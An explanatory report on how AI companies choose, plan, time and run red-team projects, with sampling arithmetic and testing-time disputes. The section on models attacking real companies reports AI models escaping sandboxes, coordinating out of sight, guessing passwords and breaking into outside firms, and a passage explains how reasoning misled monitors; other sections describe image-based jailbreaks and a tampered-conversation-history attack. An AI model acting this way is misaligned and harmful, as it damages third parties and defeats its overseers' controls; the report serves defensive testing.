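| Period | Generative AI cases | Sensitive Use cases | AI Red Team operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to October 2024 | No figure | No figure | Over 80, covering more than 100 products |
| 2024 | More than 1,300 | No figure | 67 |
| 2025 | No figure | No figure | More than 100 |
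| July 2025 to June 2026 | Nearly 2,500 | More than 450 | No figure |

The operation counts for 2024 and 2025 are consistent with Microsoft's statement that the team's testing grew by a factor of 1.5, since 67 × 1.5 is about 100.

The 100 operations and 2,500 cases work out to about 4 operations per 100 cases, but this ratio is rough because the two periods overlap by only six months. In 2024, when both figures cover the same year, the ratio was about 5 per 100. Operations then grew by half while cases nearly doubled, so the red team may be reaching a smaller share of launches. But Microsoft changed its intake process between the two counts, and "case" may not mean quite the same thing in both.

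One operation can also cover several products, and a complicated product may need more than one operation. The figures for October 2024 work out at roughly 1.25 products per operation.

The ratio looks less alarming because many cases in 2024 came from teams that were upgrading the model in an existing product or adding languages, and few of those changes need a full attack. Testing a model also benefits every product built on it, although the test doesn't cover what each product adds.

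The comparison with Sensitive Use cases is more worrying. If the red team had spent all 100 operations on Sensitive Use cases and covered 1.25 cases in each, it would have reached about 28% of the 450. The real share must be lower, because the team also tests models. So most of the launches that Microsoft considers sensitive probably go ahead without an operation by the central team. They depend on the reviewers' advice, the product team's own tests and, in some cases, outside help. Over the year, Microsoft worked with ten outside firms with general expertise in AI risk and red teaming.

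### Selection at Google and Meta

Google's 2023 slides match the kind of red team to the type of launch, but it's unclear how the company chooses between two finished products when its AI Red Team has time to test only one.

Meta puts new features for Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook through a risk review that covers far more than AI and is separate from the safety tests on its Muse Spark models. The review became controversial on 31 May 2025, when the US broadcaster NPR published *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025). According to internal documents NPR had obtained, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Fortune (2025) repeated the figure two days later but took it from NPR, so it isn't separate confirmation.

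Until then, a product team generally couldn't launch an update to billions of users without the approval of human assessors. Under the new process, the team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" that listed the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team itself would confirm that it had met those requirements. People would still review some projects by hand, for example if the risks were new or the team wanted more advice, but the product team would decide whether to request a review. According to the documents, Meta was considering automation even for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland.

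Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions on projects no human had assessed. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, went further, telling IAPP, a professional association for privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta" and accusing NPR of mischaracterising the plan.

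Sherman nevertheless confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision. The disagreement is mostly about who makes a decision when software applies a rule that people wrote earlier. His example was rules on deleting data, and his description seems fair there because staff can settle the right answer in advance. But he also listed youth protection and AI governance among the first areas for the new process, and those involve more judgement. He said the system would pass any issue not covered by the rules to a person, but that works only if the questionnaire picks up whatever is unusual about the product.

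In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Shibu's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (2025), citing Business Insider, reports that Michel Protti, the executive in charge of product compliance and privacy, told staff that technology could now handle routine processes. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, drawing on the same Business Insider story, reports that the cuts affected more than 100 people.

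Meta described the resulting system in March 2026 in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026). Protti writes that the company conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. AI fills in documents, finds the relevant requirements, and scans proposals and code for problems while engineers are still writing the code. In most cases, he writes, AI makes a first pass and experts check its accuracy. He adds that Meta wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default", which matches NPR's reporting on the company's direction.

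Protti describes a larger role for people than the 2025 documents, which refer to an "instant decision". Meta may have changed the plan after the criticism, or checking for accuracy may mean looking at a few decisions from each batch. Protti doesn't say what share of reviews a person reads. He also doesn't mention red teaming, so it's unclear whether a product with a worrying result would go to the testers in Meta Superintelligence Labs.

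### When a risky product passes as routine

The most serious mistake at intake is to treat a risky product as routine, which can happen even when everybody answers honestly. For example, a company might build a booking assistant for clinics. The team says, correctly, that the assistant manages calendars, gives no medical advice and stores no test results, so the intake software assigns it the light requirements for an office tool. But when a clinic has more patients than appointments, the assistant decides who sees a doctor that week. It should have had the equivalent of a Sensitive Use review, and would have had one if the form had asked whether the product ranks people.

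People also use general products for sensitive purposes. Microsoft's consumer products, including Bing and Copilot, receive over 50 million health questions a day, and nearly one in five health conversations with Copilot involves someone assessing their own symptoms. Microsoft gave Copilot Health a Sensitive Use review, but many people were already asking an ordinary chatbot the same kinds of question. Microsoft did not necessarily treat Copilot as routine, and it did review Copilot Voice more closely. But a form that records only a product's intended purpose would miss such use. EPIC, a US privacy campaign group, makes a similar objection to automated review at Meta, arguing that a reviewer has to understand who will use a product, in what context, and whom it will affect.

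Product teams also have reasons not to search too thoroughly for risks. Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Teams may also learn which self-assessment answers lead to extra work.

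There is a good argument for automation. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told NPR that people can only do so much in a given time, and that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, with human checks. Someone on their fortieth review of the week will probably miss things that software would catch. But software that follows a bad rule will repeat the same mistake for every similar product until somebody corrects the rule.

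A company can look for such mistakes by picking some routine launches at random and reviewing them in full, as if the software had flagged them. The reviewer shouldn't know the original risk level. They should also use the product or talk to the people who built it, because rereading the same questionnaire would probably lead to the same error. A reviewer who tried the clinic assistant would find that it was risky and that the questionnaire was missing a question, which the company could then ask about earlier launches.

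The sample has to be fairly large. Suppose a company has 2,000 routine launches a year and has misjudged 1% of them, or 20. The chance that a random sample of n launches includes at least one of the 20 is about 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 39% for 50 launches and 95% for 300. If the reviewers check 300 launches and find nothing wrong, the company can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%, but a dozen risky products could still be in use. At Meta's scale, if people skipped 90% of 20,000 reviews a year and the software misjudged 1% of those, 180 risky launches a year would go ahead without human review.

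Red team operations are too slow for this job. Twenty of them, about a fifth of Microsoft's total for 2025, would have only an 18% chance of covering at least one of the 20 misjudged launches. Even 300 full reviews would equal two-thirds of a year's Sensitive Use caseload. A company would do better to give the whole sample a short expert check and reserve the operations for launches that look suspicious. It could also check more of the launches that barely counted as routine, such as agents with limited powers. Part of the sample should still be random, or reviewers will look only where they expect trouble.

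Microsoft says it has added quality controls to make sure reviews fit the launch, and Meta conducts audits. Either might include this kind of sampling. Neither company's account includes the number of routine cases it rechecked or how many of those should have had a stricter review. Outsiders would need both numbers to judge how well the intake works.

Flaws that people report after release offer another check on the intake questions. In 2025 Microsoft's Security Response Center received over 11,000 submissions and escalated more than 600 of them to full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft could look up the risk level that each affected product received at intake. If many of the serious flaws were in products rated routine, the questions would need to change. This check takes much less work than sampling, but it finds a mistake only after customers have the product and somebody reports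 a flaw.

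## Planning and running a project

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to plan a product test by starting with the harm a failure could do, then working backwards to the ways someone might cause it. A team that starts with its favourite attacks will learn whether they work, but the results may have little to do with how the product could hurt anyone.

The team can narrow the search by considering what the system can do. A small model may be unable to decode a request written in base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and numbers, so testing it with encoded attacks would probably waste time. A larger model may decode the request and carry it out. Small models also tend to contain little information about chemical weapons, so the team may not need to test them for that risk.

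### Describing the attack

Microsoft's red team describes each attack under five headings. The system is the model or product under test. The actor is the person the testers imitate, who may be a criminal or an ordinary customer. The techniques are the testers' methods, which they match where possible to public attack catalogues maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. The weakness is the flaw that lets the attack work, and the impact is the harm that follows.

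Google's AI Red Team builds a scenario around an attacker. Fabian and Rosenblatt explain that the team first defines who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want, then works out what they would target and which steps they would take. The team also reads recent research and checks where Google is adding AI to its products, so it can drop attacks that are still too theoretical to carry out.

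The table compares the two methods using one of Microsoft's published cases, in which testers examined whether a model that accepts pictures and text would produce content that could help someone commit a crime. The entries under Microsoft's scheme are the company's own, slightly simplified. Google didn't run this test, so the last column shows how its method would apply.

| | Microsoft's scheme | Google's scenario method |
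|---|---|---|
| Target | System: a model that reads images and text | The same model, reached as a customer would reach it |
| Person | Actor: a hostile user | Attacker: someone planning a crime, with an ordinary account and no special training |
| Purpose | Impact: the model produces illegal content | Goal: get help that the model should refuse to give |
| Method | Technique: put the request in an image | Steps: ask in text, then try an image |
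| Flaw | Weakness: too little safety training | No separate entry; the exercise has to find it |

Google's method requires testers to write down the attacker's capabilities, so that they don't assume an amateur has the resources of a spy agency. Microsoft's scheme also includes people who mean no harm. In the tests with bereaved users, for example, the actor was a distressed user. Google's AI Red Team has less need for this category because its mandate is security.

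Google's team might not have thought this case worth a project. Fabian and Rosenblatt argue that a model by itself rarely attracts attackers, unless they want to steal it, and that most security problems appear once a product gives the model private data and the power to act.

Testers can miss a serious problem if they define the system too narrowly. *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes a test of an unreleased banking chatbot by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. The testers took control of the database server through a conventional software flaw. They also altered the record of the conversation that the application passed back to the model. The model accepted the false history, and the testers were able to make unauthorised changes to accounts. A project limited to the language model would have excluded both the server and the stored conversation.

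### Access and rules of engagement

The testers next need access to the system, and how much they need depends on the attack. Some attacks use a model's internal calculations to find a small change to an input that will make the model fail. These attacks take a lot of computing power and usually require full access to the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that simple methods often work as well, and sometimes better, partly because a product has weak points besides its model. In the image case, the testers reached the model through its programming interface, as a customer's software would.

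Testers also need to know which safeguards are switched on. If the developers have turned off the filters so that testers can study the model, a successful attack doesn't show that the finished product would fail. With the filters on, an attack may fail only because one of them caught it.

Before the attack starts, the team needs rules of engagement, the written limits on what it may target and do. Google has published the main points of its own. Its red teamers may attack only systems, services and devices that Alphabet, Google's parent company, fully owns and manages. They may not coerce, bribe or threaten anyone. They may never access real customer data, even if they find a flaw that could expose it. The team creates synthetic accounts to attack instead.

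Fabian and Rosenblatt acknowledge that these limits make the exercises less realistic. A criminal might bribe an employee or break in through a supplier, but the red team can't try either. They write that the team otherwise has few constraints on its targets.

The rules also require a detailed log of everything that happens during the exercise. Google uses it in three ways:

- as an audit trail, which protects live systems and data as well as the red teamers themselves;
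- to help the defenders tell the red team's activity from a real attack;
- to compare notes afterwards on what the defenders detected and what they missed.

The audit trail matters to the testers because their work looks like a crime. If a customer's file disappears during an exercise, the testers can use the log to show that they never opened it.

### Testing by hand and with tools

Testers usually begin by hand because they don't yet know which kind of attack will work. In the image case, they tried several techniques and found that the model usually refused a harmful request when they typed it but often complied when they put it in a picture. An automated test that sent ten thousand typed requests would have missed this.

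Once testers have found a promising approach, software can explore it much faster than they can by hand. PyRIT, Microsoft's free tool, contains collections of prompts, converters that rewrite them in other forms, ready-made attack strategies and programs that score the replies. A tester might give it an objective and one starting prompt. A language model then writes variations of the prompt, PyRIT sends them to the system being tested, and another model flags replies that look harmful. The tester reads the flagged replies and decides what to try next. PyRIT can also use a model without safety restrictions to attack the system automatically.

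Automatic scoring works well for simple judgements, such as whether a reply contains hate speech. Bullwinkel and colleagues found it less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where a reply can sound expert but be wrong, so the team has brought in specialists for several projects.

Language presents a similar difficulty. The team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The models' safety training had been only in English, but their refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. That result may not hold for languages with much less training data, and prompts translated from another language won't reveal insults that exist only in the local culture.

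People also have to judge how a reply would affect someone. Microsoft's red team is working with researchers and specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for conversations with distressed users. The guidelines describe the situation, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and rank the possible harm to the user. Because testers read far more disturbing material than most people, the team lets them step back from a project and offers mental health support.

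Google's head of red teams, Fabian (2026), recommends automating more of the attack in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*. He expects criminals who work in volume, such as ransomware gangs, to use AI agents, and says a red team should build its own agent to prepare the defenders. He suggests that the team start by automating one piece of an ordinary exercise, such as finding out which computers are on a network. It would add another piece in the next exercise, and later connect the pieces with a program that coordinates them. He thinks a team could have an agent that carries out whole attacks "after a handful of operations".

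This kind of agent tests the defenders as much as the software. Fabian wants companies to find out whether their staff can tell a hostile agent from the legitimate ones employees use, and whether a safeguard that needs human approval will act in time. People still have to choose which attacker to imitate and decide whether the result matters.

### How many tries are enough

The testers also have to decide how many times to repeat each attack. If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that every try fails is about 37% for 100 tries (0.99^100) and about 5% for 300 tries (0.99^300).

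To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, a team needs a number of tries roughly equal to three divided by the failure rate. A failure that happens once in a hundred replies takes about 300 tries, and one that happens once in a thousand takes about 3,000. The rarer failure can still matter, because a product that receives a million similar requests a day would fail about a thousand times daily.

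The number of replies to review grows quickly. Suppose a team tests 20 harmful requests in four languages and wants 300 replies to each request in each language. One person spending a minute on each of the 24,000 replies would need 400 hours, or ten working weeks. If software picked out the most suspicious 5%, reading those would take 20 hours. Somebody should also read a random sample of the other 95%, in case the software consistently misses one kind of harmful reply.

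How many times a team should run a prompt depends on what it wants to find out. Microsoft's gender-bias test used 50 images per prompt. If half of them showed women, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to show that a model nearly always draws secretaries as women. But if a failure occurs in 1% of outputs, a team that generates only 50 has about a 60% chance of missing it.

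A team that sees 3 failures in 300 tries will estimate the failure rate at 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 3%. A team with a limited budget should therefore save some of it to repeat the attacks that work and measure how often they succeed.

The team should also vary the prompts, because 300 repeats of one prompt measure only how often that prompt works. If the team tries 300 different wordings once each and three succeed, the average is 1%, but one of the three might work nearly every time. A real attacker would find that wording and keep using it. So it makes sense to try many wordings briefly and then repeat the successful ones. Varying the prompts also helps because real tries aren't fully independent, which makes 300 repeats less informative than the formula suggests.

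### Writing up, handing over and retesting

The write-up has to let someone else reproduce the failure. Microsoft's scheme includes a procedure, meaning the exact steps of the attack. Developers also need to know which version of the product the team tested, which safeguards were on, how many times the team tried the attack, and how many of those tries produced the failure. Without those counts, "The assistant revealed a private address" could describe a failure that happened once in 2,000 tries or every time. The team can then add a severity rating and send the finding to whoever must fix it.

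Google's red team records how well the company detected and prevented its attacks. If the team got into a system undetected, the company has to fix both the system and the detection that missed the attack. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) recommends several layers of protection against prompt attacks, including checks on a model's inputs and outputs.

After the developers make their changes, the red team should attack the product again. Microsoft calls this a break-fix cycle and ran several rounds of it on its Phi-3 models. The team needs to repeat its attacks because a fix can introduce a new risk. For example, if developers stop a model from discussing drug doses with strangers, it may also refuse to tell a nurse that a dose is dangerous.

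The retest has to be big enough to detect the change. Suppose an attack succeeded 5 times in 300 tries before the fix. If the fix does nothing, a retest of 30 tries will still show no successes about 60% of the time. A retest of 300 tries would show none less than 1% of the time, so that result would be much better evidence that the fix had an effect.

A retest covers only the attacks the team knows about. Fabian and Crisp advise red teams to try new techniques on products they have already tested, since these may reveal flaws that earlier exercises missed. A company with many products therefore needs to keep old test accounts and write-ups usable.

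### When models under test attacked real companies

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had entered outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Several of these evaluations used contests in which a model has to break into a fictional company and retrieve hidden text called a flag. Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv, ran the tests in three of the four cases.

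| Company | When it happened | Who ran the test | What the company blamed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2026 | OpenAI | Models that got around its controls, and gaps in its own monitoring and response | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, faster alerts |
| Anthropic | January 2026, and from April 2026 | Irregular | Internet access left open by mistake; later also the models' reasoning and recklessness | Live blocking, stronger isolation, rules for outside testers |
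| Meta | Disclosed in August 2026 | Irregular | A misconfiguration by Irregular | Not established |
| Google | May 2026 | Irregular | Unintended internet access during the test | Irregular changed its testing processes, with Google's help |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious case. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with their safeguards reduced. The models were supposed to work separately and have no internet access. They got around both restrictions, shared information, and broke into the research systems of OpenAI and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to look for answers to the test.

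The choice of tasks probably made this worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the models discussed on their improvised message board. Some tasks may have no known solution. A human tester stuck on an impossible task would probably complain to the organiser, but the models rarely gave up, and some kept trying riskier methods.

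OpenAI also had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it hadn't run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several earlier signs. In late May, one team had seen a model using the message board, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand its significance. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for any training or evaluation in which its more capable models use tools.

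OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The prompts had wrongly stated that the models had no internet access, and they hadn't specified which systems the models could attack.

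The office of US Representative Casar criticised Anthropic for taking about three months to detect the first of these incidents, and saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught them. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its July search had missed, so the delay was longer than first thought. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Logs on this scale are useful only if a person or program reads them soon enough to act.

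Meta disclosed much less. It told reporters that Irregular had accidentally given a Meta model internet access, and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that Meta was still investigating. Huo (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta that misconfigurations were unacceptable "when the stakes are this high", and called for federal standards for such tests.

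Google's case became public last, although it happened before Meta's disclosure and OpenAI's breach. Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, once by guessing a password and twice by using login details it found in public repositories. Irregular told Google about the incidents in late July. Google judged that it didn't need to announce them and confirmed them on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google's reason was that its safety checks had worked as intended because Gemini stopped each time.

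Google was too quick to take comfort from the model stopping in all three cases, since a model that stops only half the time would do the same about one time in eight. In a similar case at Anthropic, an internal research model ended its attack after identifying the target as real. When researchers later re-ran the model from points partway through the attack, it usually continued.

Anthropic also had to correct its first explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, largely because the models' written reasoning described the targets as simulated. It later concluded that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now blames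 the models' biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection.

### Limits that work on an agent

Google's rules of engagement, published two months earlier, would have barred a Google red teamer from guessing a password belonging to a company that Alphabet doesn't own. Those rules may not have formally covered a test run by Irregular, but they wouldn't have stopped Gemini even if they had. A red teamer knows the rules before a project begins, can ask a colleague about an unfamiliar system, and may lose their job for attacking it, whereas a model is constrained only by its prompt, its training and what the test environment lets it reach.

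Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) tells outside testers to specify the permitted targets and actions in every prompt, and to write the limits as instructions. If somebody has left a connection open, the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies, but the statement "You do not have internet access" is false and may lead the model to treat real websites as part of the exercise.

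Instructions alone aren't enough to keep AI testers within a project's limits. Anthropic built a simulated contest whose only solution lay outside the stated limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. These models may behave differently on real systems, but companies wouldn't accept a human tester who broke the rules that often.

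The test environment therefore has to enforce the limits. Anthropic now expects testers to block internet access by default and to verify the block before every evaluation. They should first ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment. They should also confirm that each task can be solved, which would address OpenAI's problem with impossible tasks. If a test needs internet access, testers must show that they can detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits. In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took unauthorised actions.

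Sealed environments can also fail. OpenAI had tested its own, but the models escaped by combining several unknown flaws. Testers therefore also need to monitor what a model does, as well as what it writes. Anthropic found that one kind of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

The same precautions would apply, probably more strictly, to the attacking agent Fabian recommends, because a red team would use it on the company's real network. His article doesn't discuss rules of engagement for it. A team could give the agent only synthetic accounts, limit the addresses it can reach and set it to stop when it finds customer data.

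It would also need a quick way to stop the agent. OpenAI expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Fabian warns that agents often achieve their goals before an analyst has time to review an alert, so half an hour may be too long. OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdowns for severe cases, and Anthropic's new monitor blocks suspicious actions before the model can carry them out.

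## How long a project takes

In June 2022 Microsoft and Google each told a reporter that their red team projects usually lasted between one and a half and three months (Tech Brew, *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams*, 2022). Microsoft's figure came from Siva Kumar, and Google's came from Anne Peckham, who managed ProFair. That programme tested whether products treated particular groups unfairly, for example whether an image classifier worked less well on darker skin.

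Both figures are old. At the time, Microsoft's team still worked mainly on models that sort or score inputs. Google didn't announce its AI Red Team until the following year, so Peckham's range describes a different group with a different mandate.

Peckham said that in a ProFair project, her team studied the product's purpose and likely users, designed a test, and collected data for it. Sometimes the testers then attacked the product together in a live session, where one would report a worrying result and ask the others to try it another way. Finally, they evaluated the results and worked with the developers on mitigations. A three-month project may therefore have included only a few weeks of attacks. Tech Brew doesn't give a similar breakdown for Microsoft's range.

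Westerhoff told Microsoft Research in 2025 that her team tailors its testing heavily at the start of each engagement, depending on which systems and data the product can reach and how much people trust it. She also said the team was investing in longer-term forms of red teaming, but she didn't give a typical project length.

Project length varies even more outside the large companies. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) groups published exercises with human testers by whether they took less than an hour, hours or days, or weeks. The length depends partly on who does the testing. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* compares six cases and finds that crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks, spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task. For two other cases, involving OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, it reports six to seven months of red teaming before release.

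| Company | What it tested | Length | What the length covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Machine learning systems, 2022 | Usually 1.5 to 3 months | Not established | Tech Brew |
| Google (ProFair) | Products, for fairness, 2022 | Usually 1.5 to 3 months | Probably preparation, testing and advice on fixes | Tech Brew |
| Google (AI Red Team) | AI products | Not established | Not established | None |
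| Anthropic | An early Claude model | 6 to 7 months | Red teaming before release | *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | About 6 months | Testing before release | The Decoder |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, by outside red teamers | Early March to late June 2024 | Four rounds of testing, while developers improved the mitigations | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, for catastrophic risks | One week | Testing only, after several weeks of preparation | Sun Journal |
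| OpenAI | o3 | Days | Testers' time with the model | The Decoder |
| Meta, Amazon, Nvidia | Not established | Not established | Not established | None |

These lengths aren't directly comparable, because Microsoft's figure is for a project by its own staff, while the GPT-4 figure covers the months in which outsiders tried successive versions of one model.

### The dispute over OpenAI's testing time

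The best-documented dispute over testing time concerns OpenAI, which gave testers a generous amount of time for GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company started recruiting outside experts to probe the model in August 2022. It released GPT-4 in March 2023. Testers later remembered having about six months, which fits those dates.

The first complaint concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI tested under its new Preparedness Framework and released in May 2024. Three people told the Washington Post, in a story reprinted by the Sun Journal, that members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, and OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party.

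A member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that the team had a week for the tests but said this was long enough to complete them. He described several weeks of preparation, including dry runs and bookings for human evaluators in different cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. He still thought the schedule had been a mistake, and recalled the team saying afterwards, "Let's not do it again." A company spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and promised more time in future.

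The fallback plan was a good precaution because it made it much easier for the company to act on a bad result. But it could help only with problems that the testers found during the week. The preparedness team warned the Safety Advisory Group, which advises OpenAI's leaders on such risks, that it would also have little time to analyse the results.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model's safety report, describes a much longer effort, in which more than 100 outside red teamers tested versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June. Between them they spoke 45 languages. The first phase had 10 testers, the second 30, and the last two 65 each. In the last phase, testers used the model's voice mode in an iPhone app, as a customer would.

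OpenAI spent one week testing the model for catastrophic risks and nearly four months on another set of tests. The longer campaign doesn't fully resolve the complaint, because its testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, couldn't replace specialists in biological weapons. Part of the campaign also took place after the May launch. OpenAI had held back some of the multimedia features to continue its safety work, so the voice mode got more testing before release than the text model did.

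The second complaint came in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and many other outlets repeated the story, but all relied on the Financial Times. Its sources, according to TechBriefly (2025), were eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers. One, who was testing OpenAI's o3 model, said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important."

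METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, also complained, and did so under its own name. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* relays a METR blog post saying the group had "relatively little time" with o3, and less than it had for OpenAI's earlier model o1. This is second-hand, but it makes the newspaper's account more credible because METR put its relationship with OpenAI at some risk by saying so.

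OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Heidecke's argument works for some tests. A company with a list of 5,000 prompts and a program to score the replies can run them in an afternoon, and more time would add nothing. The argument works much less well for finding unknown problems. Windows Central, citing the Financial Times, reports that testers did not find dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 until two months into their work. A team that stopped after a week would have missed them, however many computers it had.

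The GPT-4 example may exaggerate how long later projects need. Its testers were exploring an unfamiliar kind of model, and people who have already tested three similar ones know better where to look. But each new model can do things its predecessors couldn't, and testers' earlier experience is less help with those. It isn't clear what the capabilities in the GPT-4 example were, or whether the two months were spent on difficult testing or on waiting for access.

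A company can also meet a short schedule partly by leaving out its slowest test. OpenAI had promised to give some models extra training in a dangerous subject, such as biology, to find out how much they could help a determined person misuse them. This test requires specially prepared data and outside experts. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI had run it only on older, less capable models.

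The two sides also disagreed about which version to test. A former technical employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during development. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Testing checkpoints lets testers start earlier. Even with GPT-4, OpenAI ran its internal attacks on the launch version on 10 March 2023, only four days before the public release. Having only a few days with the final version is alarming if the testers are new to the model, but much less so if they have spent three months on its predecessors and are checking that nothing has changed.

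These complaints are about 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI may test differently now. It is unclear whether the system cards for 2026 models state how long testers had. To settle the matter, a card would have to give the dates when each group's access began and ended, and which version the group had. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks while it strengthened and red teamed its research environments, where it trains and tests models. This shows that it will delay some work for safety, but the pause was for work on those environments, so it doesn't show how long testers get with a model before launch.

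### What makes a project longer or shorter

New kinds of harm take time because nobody has a test for them yet. While testing GPT-4o's voice mode, red teamers found rare cases in which the model imitated the user's voice. OpenAI then had to decide which voices to allow, train the model to use them, and build a separate program to end the conversation if it detected any other voice. It also had to test that program, which caught every meaningful deviation in internal tests. A harmful text reply might have required only adding a few examples to an existing filter.

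Giving a model tools also makes a project longer. An agent that can read files and send email can do harm in many more ways than a chatbot, and testers need to set up accounts, files and fake recipients before they can test for those harms. They may also have to restore everything after each attempt, because the agent may have deleted files that the next test needs.

Using outside experts adds weeks of preparation before testing starts. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a campaign that begins with choosing testers to suit the open questions about the model. The company then decides which version of the model they will get, and prepares an interface, instructions and a format for their findings. A chemist who has never used the interface will need help with it. If the experts are going to test the model without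 its safeguards, engineers may have to set up a version that the company doesn't normally run.

Retests lengthen a project too, particularly if the testers have to wait for developers to build mitigations. The wait may last longer than the testing. A ten-week project might consist of three weeks of attacks, six weeks of work on mitigations, and one week of repeated attacks. A company that counts only the attacks would report this project as four weeks long.

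Companies can save time by reusing tests. For GPT-4o, OpenAI took its existing written tests, turned the questions into speech with another program, and played them to the model. OpenAI therefore had a large set of voice tests without having to write new questions. But it had to leave out some material, such as computer code, that makes little sense when read aloud. Synthetic speech recorded without background noise also differs a lot from the speech of someone who is frightened and shouting in a noisy place.

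Ahmad and colleagues recommend turning the results of human red teaming into repeatable evaluations, so that the next team doesn't have to start from nothing. Google's Fabian also wants red teams to build their attacking agents gradually, automating one piece at a time. The time this saves is useful only if the team spends it on something new, because rerunning last year's attacks shows only whether last year's problems have come back.

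A launch date limits the time available for a project but doesn't speed up the work. The testers can add people, as OpenAI did with its evaluators in several cities, which helps if the work is easy to divide. Twenty people can read 2,000 replies much faster than two can. But they can't retest a repair before the developers finish it, and they won't finish twenty times faster if an attack depends on one tester gradually learning how a model behaves.

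### What 100 projects a year implies

Microsoft does not appear to have published a current average project length, but the number of projects its team handles each year limits what that average could be. By Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, the average number of projects open at once equals the number started per year multiplied by their average length in years. Microsoft's total for 2025 was roughly 100 projects, so an average length of six weeks would mean about 12 open at once (100 × 6/52).

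The next table adds the assumptions that three testers work on each project and that no tester works on more than one project at a time. Microsoft hasn't confirmed either assumption.

| Assumed average length | Projects open at once | Testers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | About 4 | About 12 |
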